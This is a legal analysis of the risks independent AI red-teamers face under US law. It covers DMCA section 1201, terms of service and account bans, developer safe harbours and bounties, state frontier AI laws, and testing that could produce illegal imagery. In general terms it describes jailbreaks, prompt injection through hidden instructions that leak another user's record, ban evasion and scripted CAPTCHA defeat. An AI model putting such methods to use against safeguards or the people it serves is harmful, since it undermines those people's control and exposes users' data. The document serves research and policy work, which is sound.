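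The researcher could reasonably object that this rule lets an agency end an embarrassing investigation by banning the investigator. As the law stands, her safest response is to stop testing, preserve what she has found and ask in writing for permission to continue, which the agency has no duty to grant.

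## Copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks, even for someone who copies nothing, so it can apply to people who only want to examine a program for flaws. In 2024 AI researchers asked the government for an exemption and didn't get one. But the official who recommended the refusal concluded that the techniques the researchers had described probably did not violate the ban.

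### How the ban works

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, when copyright owners feared that anyone could make near-perfect digital copies of their works and distribute them on a vast scale. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes an access control as a technical measure that normally requires users to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, before they can access the work. Encryption on a film disc is an access control because only a player with the right key can show the film. To circumvent an access control is to decrypt the work or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the control without the owner's authority.

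In an AI product, an access control might be the encryption on a model file stored in a phone, or a licence check that stops a program from starting. Terms of service are not access controls because they are not technical measures.

A person who bypasses a technical lock breaks the law, whatever they do next. Fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research, is a defence to copyright infringement, but bypassing a lock is a separate violation. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, a law firm's guide, warns against assuming that fair use alone settles the matter.

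Courts disagree about whether bypassing a lock must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door remotes, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played an online game automatically. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, so a tester of their models can't count on the more lenient rule.

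Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for either actual losses or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Statutory damages require no proof of financial loss, so a company could find this law easier to use than the CFAA against a tester who did no damage. Automated testing could also raise the total. Statutory damages for a thousand acts would be $200,000 to $2.5 million, although a tester could argue that one campaign was one act.

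Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. This provision poses little risk to unpaid academics, but bug bounty hunters may meet the financial-gain condition because they work for money.

Section 1201 also bans distributing tools designed mainly to bypass technical locks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine's website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. A researcher who breaks a lock may therefore take a greater risk by releasing her code than by describing her findings in a paper.

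Publishing research can also draw legal threats under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In 2001, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in digital music protection after the recording industry warned them that they could be liable. They presented it later that year, after the industry said it did not intend to sue.

### Exceptions for security research

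Congress wrote an exception for security testing into section 1201 itself. It allows a person to access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, but only if the computer's owner or operator has authorized her. The testing must not infringe copyright or break other laws, including the CFAA. A court must also consider whether she used what she learned solely to improve the owner's or operator's security or shared it directly with the developer, and whether she handled it in a way that did not help others break the law. The exception can cover someone testing a program on her own computer, since she can authorize herself, but it does almost nothing for an independent researcher testing a company's hosted chatbot without authorization.

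Congress created a procedure for granting temporary exemptions for uses that the built-in exceptions don't cover. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects petitions and evidence and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the 2024 round more than two dozen.

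Supporters of an exemption bear the burden of proving that at least some of the works are under copyright, that their intended use is likely to be lawful under copyright law, that section 1201 prevents that use, and that the resulting harm is occurring or will probably occur within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office wants "real, tangible, and concrete" evidence and does not count "mere inconveniences". Even if a petition succeeds, the Librarian cannot lift the ban on distributing tools for bypassing locks or excuse anyone from a contract or another law.

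The first exemption for security research, in 2006, covered only music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws on people's computers. It followed a scandal over hidden software that Sony BMG had put on its discs. An exemption for video games followed in 2010 and lapsed in 2012. A much broader exemption in 2015 covered programs in consumer devices, voting machines, vehicles and certain medical devices, though most researchers had to wait a year before using it. In 2018 the Librarian of Congress removed the list of eligible devices and the requirement to work in a "controlled" environment.

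Until 2021, a researcher who broke any other law also lost the exemption. Someone who violated the CFAA, perhaps on a disputed reading of it, could therefore face a copyright claim for the same act. The Librarian of Congress replaced that condition with a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws, and renewed the exemption in 2024.

The current exemption lets a researcher bypass a lock on a device she acquired lawfully, or on someone else's computer with the authorization of its owner or operator. In both cases, she must act solely for good-faith security research, which the exemption defines in much the same terms as the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy. She also must not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

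These terms suit a researcher testing her own router or an open model on her own computer. They are poorly suited to research into trustworthiness flaws and to testing hosted AI, which runs on the machines of a company that has not agreed to the test.

### The 2024 petition on generative AI

The AI case began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who asked for an exemption to study biases in "generative AI models", with measures to prevent misuse. The Hacking Policy Council, a security industry group, along with OpenPolicy and a group of academic researchers, supported the petition but soon asked for a much broader exemption, covering any computer program on a device "on which an AI system operates". Their draft also broadened the purpose from bias to AI "alignment" or "trustworthiness", which included discrimination, toxic content, infringing outputs and other unwanted behaviour. Like the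 security exemption, it required either a lawfully acquired device or the authorization of the system's owner or operator.

The supporters submitted published research as examples of the work they wanted to protect. One study tested jailbreak prompts on thirteen kinds of request from OpenAI's usage policy, including malware, hate speech and health advice. The supporters also listed obstacles to such work: account requirements, restrictions on purchase and use, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user may send) and safeguards that block harmful outputs. They argued, citing the safe harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues, that researchers held back because they feared lawsuits and account bans.

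HackerOne raised the concern that a developer might welcome bias research on its model while the separate organization that runs a copy of the model does not. This problem applies to many government chatbots. The Register found that HackerOne had given no evidence for the concern.

Two parts of the executive branch backed the researchers. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in April 2024 in support of protecting good-faith research into harmful AI outputs as well as security flaws. NTIA, in its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but doubted that several of the obstacles supporters listed were access controls at all. If the Copyright Office shared that doubt, NTIA wanted it to state explicitly which measures and techniques fell outside section 1201, because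 the uncertainty was discouraging research. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research.

The opponents included ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, and film and entertainment industry groups. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs complained that the list of purposes was "effectively without any limit at all" and that the exemption might extend to disc players. A coalition of copyright owners feared that the exemption could cover "any computer under the sun" and give researchers access to creative works. These fears had some basis, because many devices now run some kind of AI and the supporters' draft would have covered other programs on the same device, even those outside the AI system.

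The disc licensing bodies also argued that getting past a model's safety guardrails "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work". This argument turned out to favour the researchers, because if it is correct, a jailbreak bypasses no access control and so needs no exemption.

### Why the Register refused

The Register began by narrowing the request to match the evidence. She considered only good-faith trustworthiness research on programs that form part of generative AI systems, and only systems that companies offer online as a service. The supporters had not shown that section 1201 was holding up research on other kinds of AI or on models that people can download. Their evidence suggested that researchers favoured downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts for testing them.

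This exposed a flaw in the supporters' draft, which would have protected researchers testing a hosted system only if they had the operator's authorization. The researchers who complained lacked that authorization, and anyone the copyright owner has authorized needs no exemption. The supporters had copied a condition that makes sense for ordinary security testing into a proposal meant to help uninvited testers.

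The supporters did fairly well on two of the legal tests. The Register accepted that their use was likely to be lawful under copyright law. She also thought that copyright probably protected some of the programs in an AI system, such as those that filter prompts or track usage. She left open whether copyright protects the models themselves. She noted that even if it does, users of an online service may never access the model, because other software can stand between them and it.

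The exemption's supporters lost because they did not show that section 1201 caused the problems they described. The researchers' main fears came from companies' control over their own services. Even if the Librarian had granted the exemption, a company could still have closed an account for jailbreaking. The Register also found it unlikely that the research techniques at issue involved section 1201 at all.

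The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that refusing the proposed AI security exemption was not a judgment on the research, saying, "It simply is not within the scope of 1201."

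### How the refusal helped researchers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal "actually good news". The Center runs the Hacking Policy Council, so it was close to the losing side. According to the Center, the Register concluded that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account after a ban do not by themselves violate section 1201, and that evading rate limits generally doesn't either.

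The statute's definitions help explain why. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot uses the same program before and after the jailbreak, and she needs no key to access it. The safeguard affects what the program produces, not whether she can use it. Someone who opens a second account gets a new password from the company and uses the login page as designed. A rate limit restricts how much she can use a program she can already access.

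To win an exemption, the supporters had to argue that their everyday methods were probably illegal. They lost, but they got an official opinion that the methods were probably legal. NTIA had complained that neither side in these proceedings has much incentive to examine whether a measure counts as an access control. In this case the disc licensing bodies raised the question, and their argument and NTIA's request for a clear answer may have helped researchers more than the petition did.

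The Register's opinion would not bind a judge. Congress gave the Librarian the power to grant exemptions, but it did not give the force of law to the Register's reasons for refusing one. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, decided four months before the refusal, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, though they can still follow an agency's reading if they find it persuasive. They may find this one persuasive because it comes from the office that specializes in the subject and has unusually broad support, with NTIA and one set of opponents expressing similar doubts. But the Register worked from what she called a thin record, and she described only what was likely.

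A developer seeking a contrary precedent would probably start with *MDY v. Blizzard*. Blizzard's security program, Warden, detected software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically and cut off the players using it. MDY sold such software and designed it to evade Warden. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the live experience of the game, so MDY had unlawfully sold a circumvention tool. An AI company could compare Warden to the software it uses to detect and ban jailbreakers. But the game's images and sounds had human authors, and US copyright law does not protect text that a model generates without one. The company would therefore struggle to name a copyrighted work to which its detector controls access, other than the program the tester was already using.

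Even if a court disagreed with the Register, her analysis could limit the consequences for researchers. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a researcher willfully broke a law that the Copyright Office thought did not apply. In a civil case, a judge may reduce or cancel damages for researchers who had no reason to believe they were violating section 1201. Alger, in *Security Magazine*, also expected the finding to help researchers answer threats of lawsuits over common techniques. This may be the finding's main practical value, because a well-founded reply can end a dispute before the researcher has to pay for a trial.

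### What remains exposed

Researchers face the clearest legal risk when they break encryption to look for something other than a security flaw. Suppose a researcher buys hiring software that runs on her own computer and contains an encrypted model. The security exemption allows her to decrypt the model to find out whether an attacker could extract applicants' files, but not to find out whether it ranks applicants by race. A project with both aims may also fall outside the exemption, because she must act "solely" for security research. The Register's 2024 analysis is little help to her because it covers only generative systems that companies offer online.

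Some ways of getting into online services can also break this ban. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court in California found that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, was probably an access control. A tester who opens a second account by hand therefore faces less legal risk than one who uses a script to defeat CAPTCHAs and open five hundred. Courts have disagreed about whether using another person's valid password is circumvention, but a researcher who did so would have a serious problem under the CFAA either way.

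For the researcher testing the benefits chatbot, section 1201 is a smaller worry than the CFAA. The Register's analysis suggests that her jailbreak prompts in step (a) and her hidden instructions in step (b) are not circumvention. The other applicant's record is private, but it consists mostly of facts, which copyright does not protect. That would change if her instructions also broke a lock on the contractor's software, such as encryption protecting its source code. The security exemption would not excuse that, because she is using somebody else's computer without authorization. Opening a second account in step (c) is probably lawful under section 1201, though risky under the CFAA. In step (d), she can publish her findings and prompts without violating the ban on circumvention tools, as long as the prompts do not circumvent anything.

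### The 2027 rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office is considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. In a notice of October 28, 2026, the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew substantial opposition and will get a full review, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions up for renewal, so researchers can expect to keep that exemption. Renewal preserves the existing wording, so the exemption will still not cover research into bias and other trustworthiness flaws.

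The Office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions, and the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. None of these concerns AI research, though Gayed does not describe all ten. Supporters of a proposed class must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Supporters and neutral parties can reply until March 22.

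Judging by the 2024 refusal, a stronger AI petition would identify a specific product and lock, such as the encrypted model in the hiring software, and a researcher who abandoned a bias study because of section 1201. It would also have to show that she could not get the same answer by submitting invented applications and comparing the scores, which requires no decryption. Petitions for this round closed on August 24, 2026. Unless one of the ten classes covers their work, AI researchers will have to wait for exemptions that begin in October 2030, or persuade Congress to act sooner. The Register has told Congress that it is time to consider making some exemptions permanent, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, but her example was repairing farm machinery.

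## Terms of service, account bans and the protection companies offer

People who test a developer's model have usually accepted a contract that forbids jailbreaking. The developer can close their accounts if they breach it, so it rarely needs a hacking or copyright claim to stop them. Suing them for damages would be harder, because the developer would have to prove a loss. Several developers promise not to sue people who report security flaws, and some pay selected outsiders to find jailbreaks, but uninvited testers looking for trustworthiness flaws usually get neither the promise nor the payment.

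### How a usage policy becomes a contract

A usage policy becomes binding through the terms of service, which users accept when they open an account, usually by clicking a button. American courts generally enforce such terms, even against users who never read them, if the website gave reasonably clear notice and the user signalled agreement. Courts are more sceptical when the only notice is a link at the bottom of a page, so someone who uses a chatbot without an account may not have agreed to any terms.

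As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to intentionally bypass the guardrails in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. It also forbids opening a new account to get around a ban. The policy also covers people who use other companies' products built on Anthropic's model, Claude. But publishing a policy does not create a contract with someone who has never seen it, so such a person probably has no contractual duty to Anthropic unless she accepted the rules another way, such as through the terms of the product she was using.

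The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to cover the loss, and a jailbreak may use only a little computing power, which the researcher has already paid for. Courts do not normally award punitive damages, and after *Van Buren* a breach of terms alone is unlikely to be a federal crime. A company can, however, ask for an injunction ordering the researcher to stop, and some contracts make the losing side pay legal fees. The $500,000 judgment against hiQ shows that contract claims can be expensive for a business that copies data on a large scale. A researcher who sends a few hundred prompts has much less to fear from a judgment, but may not be able to afford the defence.

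### Two accusations against critics

X Corp.'s 2023 suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how far a company can use its terms of service against a critic. The Center, a nonprofit, had published reports on hate speech on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. X Corp. alleged that the Center had breached X's terms by copying posts automatically and had used someone else's login to reach data in a commercial analysis tool. The company sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertising it had lost after the reports came out.

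In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X Corp. had not sued for defamation, and the judge would not let it use a contract claim to recover losses caused by the reports' publication. He relied partly on a California law against suits meant to silence people on public issues. X Corp. appealed.

The same reasoning would help a researcher whose published jailbreak drove away a developer's customers. It would help less if her testing itself caused a loss, for example through an outage, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge in California. Suits like this can also deter research before a court decides them. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them.

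The other accusation came from OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023 and showed the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms.

Longpre and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI researchers face real legal risks, but the evidence is fairly weak. OpenAI made the accusation while defending itself and did not sue the Times for hacking. Its motion rested mainly on copyright arguments, and it was accusing a large company that was gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Still, a leading developer had described prompting as hacking in a court filing, which could worry a university lawyer asked to approve a red teaming project.

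### Why an account ban can end a project

A company can close an account without proving any loss. Its terms usually let it end the service when it suspects a breach, so a banned researcher would have few grounds to sue. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation.

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of some researchers doing public interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge whether the suspensions were reasonable.

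"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He and Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action. In the December 2023 version, it told users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

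Fear of a ban can also change what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks, such as testing text instead of more provocative images, and that some may share findings only with close contacts. Many wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something. This evidence comes from informal conversations among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues, who wanted companies to change their policies. But the sample leaves out anyone too worried to start, so it may understate the deterrent effect.

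Researchers can avoid bans by testing open models, such as Meta's Llama, on their own computers. But a downloaded model lacks the filters, connected tools and live data of a finished product, so testing it would not reveal whether a benefits chatbot shows one applicant's file to another.

### The March 2024 comparison

Longpre and colleagues compared the main AI systems of seven developers. They checked whether each developer offered a public API, access to more than the model's final outputs, a programme for researchers, a bug bounty and a legal safe harbour. They also checked whether each one disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, justified its decisions and allowed appeals. The table shows their findings on legal protection and enforcement.

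| Developer, early 2024 | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users some justification | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at its sole discretion | Little or nothing | No | No |
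| Cohere | Allowed adversarial testing if users reported harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise | Little or nothing | No | No |
| Google | None | Little or nothing | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Little or nothing | No | Yes |

OpenAI had added its protection for "academic model safety research" that January, after reading a draft of the paper. The researchers still found the protection's scope unclear, but OpenAI's quick response suggests that public comparison can lead a company to change its policy.

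The researchers published the comparison alongside an open letter asking companies for two commitments. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that both should cover research into any flaw, including outputs that a company's terms prohibit.

The first commitment is a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. It would also treat that research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's data. The company could not reserve the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

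The second is a technical safe harbour. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. To help it recognize them, Longpre and colleagues suggest two arrangements:

- Universities, nonprofits or a government research programme could approve researchers and issue them with traceable access keys. The approving organization would answer for any misuse of its keys.
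- Researchers could register their plans in advance. If the company later flagged an account, it could compare the activity with the plan, and a suspended researcher could appeal to an independent reviewer, perhaps with a decision due within 30 days.

Either arrangement would help a professor more than a hobbyist. The registration system, as sketched, would check whether the account holder is at a recognized research institution, and many capable testers are not.

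### What developers promise now

The comparison is out of date because developers have since built more ways to report AI flaws, but much of the gap in legal protection remains. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

OpenAI has gone furthest in accepting reports of flaws that are not conventional security bugs. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injection that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm. It also covers ways of evading account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, and anyone testing connections to third-party tools must obey the third parties' terms.

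OpenAI runs a private programme for some jailbreaks. It pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological safety challenge.

Inviting people to look for a flaw implies some permission to do so, but a reward is not the same as legal protection. As of June 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page welcomed "hackers acting in good faith" and referred them to the bounty rules, but contained no promise not to sue. The July 2024 bounty rules did refer to a safe harbour, which OpenAI denied to anyone who used threats or extortion.

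Anthropic separates security flaws from model behaviour more sharply. Its public bounty rules of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In both documents, Anthropic nonetheless invites people to email it about jailbreaks. A researcher may therefore report a jailbreak, but Anthropic's usage policy forbids searching for one without permission.

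A researcher can get permission to look for universal jailbreaks by applying to Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which gives accepted participants free access to a model for this work. Anthropic's usage policy also allows legal security testing of other systems if their owners authorize it or if it falls within the scope of an authorized disclosure policy.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure rules, but only if it finds "in our sole determination" that the researcher made a good-faith effort. The promise includes no statement that the research is authorized under the CFAA. Researchers must also keep a flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can disclose it, and the rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aimed to authorize disclosure within 90 days.

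Other large developers have drawn similar lines:

- **Google** opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It paid for attacks that made an assistant leak data or act against its user, but excluded jailbreaks and other content problems.
- **Microsoft** has run a bounty for its AI assistants since 2023, mainly for security flaws. Its subsidiary GitHub considers research within its own bounty rules "authorized" under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but that promise does not cover Microsoft's models.
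- **Meta**'s 2024 safe harbour appeared to cover attacks that extracted training data from Llama 2, but not attacks that produced hate speech.
- **xAI**, which makes the Grok chatbot, had a usage policy in early 2025 that let people bypass safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team or had the company's approval.

### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

HackerOne's framework of January 2026 offers standard safe harbour wording for AI research that any company on its platform can adopt. According to HackerOne's guidance, new programmes include its older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in displays a badge on its page and cannot switch the protection off by itself.

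HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized", the key term in the CFAA, but limits the protection to AI systems "owned or controlled by" the company and to research reported to it while the programme is active. A researcher who published her findings without reporting them could be unprotected, and perhaps so could one who found nothing to report.

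The company makes three promises. It will exempt the research from any conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". It will not sue or report the researcher, even if she bypassed technological protections, which addresses liability under Section 1201. If someone else takes legal action against her, it will make known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information. This can help her defence, but the company does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

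The definition of good-faith AI research covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes many trustworthiness flaws. It omits the word "solely", which is in HackerOne's security definition, so a researcher who also wants to write a paper is more likely to qualify. But the researcher must use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or of "those who use" it. If hiring software ranks applicants by race, its user is the employer, so a cautious lawyer might question whether research meant to protect the applicants qualifies.

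The statement's examples of conduct that may not count as good faith include demanding payment for findings, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor. A researcher who is in doubt should ask the company first.

Two omissions weaken the protection. The statement doesn't explicitly commit the company to leaving the researcher's account open, although the exemption from the terms removes the usual reason for closing it. It also doesn't specify who settles a dispute over good faith. In its guidance, HackerOne advises that the company should not decide alone and should not withdraw the protection retroactively, but the statement includes neither rule. Adopting the statement also doesn't widen the list of systems open to testing, so a company could display the badge and leave its main model off the list.

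### What a company's promise cannot do

A company cannot bind prosecutors, but a clear statement that it authorized the research would make a CFAA prosecution much harder, because the government would have to prove that the access was unauthorized. A bare promise not to sue, like Anthropic's, would help a defendant less.

A developer's safe harbour also does not stop another company that uses its model, such as a bank running a chatbot, from suing a tester. A tester who has the bank's permission is still bound by the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems run by its service providers, including those under an Anthropic domain, so testers cannot rely on the web address to tell whether a system is covered.

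Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic applies the old rules to flaws that researchers disclosed before a change, but this does not help someone who is still testing when the new rules take effect. If a company sued a researcher after promising not to, she could argue that she had reasonably relied on the promise, which courts sometimes accept. That argument is weaker when the company has reserved the sole right to decide whether she qualified for protection.

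### Why companies hesitate

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about exempting researchers from account bans. They can't see a user's motives, and a researcher's jailbreak can look exactly like a criminal's. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, criminals would make the same claim.

The number of bans makes individual review difficult. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. It does not show how many belonged to researchers, but the proportion was probably tiny, so staff would have to find them among a great many spammers and fraudsters.

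These problems are mainly arguments against a broad technical safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is easier to offer because a company can judge the researcher's conduct afterwards and can still suspend her account while it investigates. But that judgment comes too late if a model has already given someone instructions for making a weapon. A company could reasonably promise not to sue over most jailbreaks while requiring advance approval for tests involving biological weapons.

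Developers can also identify some legitimate users. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to people who pass its checks for cybersecurity or life sciences work, and OpenAI selects outside testers for its red teaming network. But in these programmes the developer chooses who examines its models. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes. An independent appeals process would reduce that problem without requiring a company to trust every user.

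### State laws on frontier AI

New state laws may give developers another reason to refuse. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examines ten bills in seven states. As of August 2026, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate developers, and most require large ones to plan for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks. None creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable.

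According to METR (2026), California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework, and other states have similar penalties. But the laws define catastrophe narrowly. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test would cause.

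The effect on researchers is an inference, and Disclose.io labels it as one. A developer cannot easily tell which request might contribute to a catastrophe, so it may restrict any request that resembles hacking. Suppose a tester asks a model to write prompt injection attacks against an AI agent she has permission to test. The model's developer sees only a request for attacks, and its lawyers now have another reason to block it. Developers refused such requests before these laws existed, so a refusal today doesn't prove the laws caused it.

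The wording of the bills affects how strong that reason is. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", whether or not a person directs it. Bills in California and several other states focus on models acting without meaningful human oversight. This excludes work a person closely directs but could include an automated test running overnight.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is better for testers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines it as accessing a system "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack, even if an AI agent carries it out alone.

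Disclose.io recommends that other states copy this definition, but it overstates the law by listing Connecticut among the states that require published safety frameworks. The act's frontier model section protects employees who report dangers and imposes no duty to limit cyberattacks. The law firm Kilpatrick confirms in *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* that Connecticut, unlike California, does not require safety plans. The act therefore gives developers little reason to block testers, even though it contains the most careful definition.

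Disclose.io also wants each bill to state that developers need not restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is authorized to test. A developer's lawyers could cite this statement when they allow such work, but it would not help an uninvited tester. Developers could write an exception for authorized testing into their frameworks without waiting for a legislature. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could override many of the state rules, and it has no provision for security research either.

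### The benefits chatbot

Suppose the benefits chatbot runs on Claude. The researcher's jailbreaks in step (a) break Anthropic's usage policy, though Anthropic would have a contract claim only if she had accepted its rules, perhaps through the agency's terms. The agency could close her account without proving a loss. In step (b), she uses hidden instructions to look for a security flaw, but Anthropic's safe harbour covers its own systems, and the agency and its contractor run the system with this flaw. If the agency had adopted HackerOne's statement and listed the chatbot as open to testing, the statement could cover steps (a) and (b), provided she reported her findings and handled the other applicant's record carefully. The contractor and Anthropic could still object. Opening a second account in step (c) would break Anthropic's explicit rule against evading bans, and the HackerOne statement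 does not clearly excuse it, so she should ask the agency first. In step (d), the reasoning in X Corp.'s case would make it hard for the agency to recover damages for embarrassment over a truthful report, but the agency, the contractor or Anthropic could still refuse to let her use its services again.

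## Testing for material that is illegal to produce or hold

A developer that promises not to sue a tester still cannot authorise her to commit a crime. This limit hardly matters in most AI testing, because the owner's consent removes the main risk under the CFAA. But consent does not protect the tester when the output itself is illegal to make, keep or share. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. Secret information about nuclear weapons is another, although liability there depends more on what the tester intends and whom she tells.

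### When the output is a crime

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, set out the legal framework in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). Two sets of federal provisions matter most for AI. The child pornography statutes cover images of real children, computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A of the criminal code covers obscene images of child sexual abuse, even if the child does not exist. Both cover visual material, so testing a chatbot that produces only text carries much less risk.

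In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects these images if they are wholly virtual and not obscene. But appeals courts have generally denied that protection to images of identifiable children, as Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026) in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*. A tester cannot know which kind of image a model will produce until it appears.

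A recent ruling gives testers little help. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of making obscene images of children with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sending them to a minor. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not punish him for possessing such virtual images in his own home, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling did not excuse producing or distributing them, and a company's office or cloud server is not a home. The protection may also shrink. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the scale of AI-generated material warrants reconsidering the reasoning in *Ashcroft*.

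Pfefferkorn explains that a tester who prompts a model for child pornography is technically requesting its production, and possesses it if the model complies. Federal law also punishes attempts, so in theory a prompt could be a crime even if the model refused. Knowingly receiving illegal images carries a minimum sentence of five years.

Prosecutors must prove that a person acted knowingly but need not prove that she meant harm, so a research purpose is no defence. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a journalist who had exchanged illegal images online and said he was researching a story. An AI tester whose images showed no real child would have a more sympathetic case, but she would still need an exception that Congress did not write.

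Congress wrote a narrow defence that suits people who come across the material by accident. It applies only to a possession charge, and only if the person had fewer than three images. The person must also promptly destroy the images, or report them to a law enforcement agency and give it access, without letting anyone else see them. A red team that generated hundreds of images to measure how often a filter fails could not use this defence.

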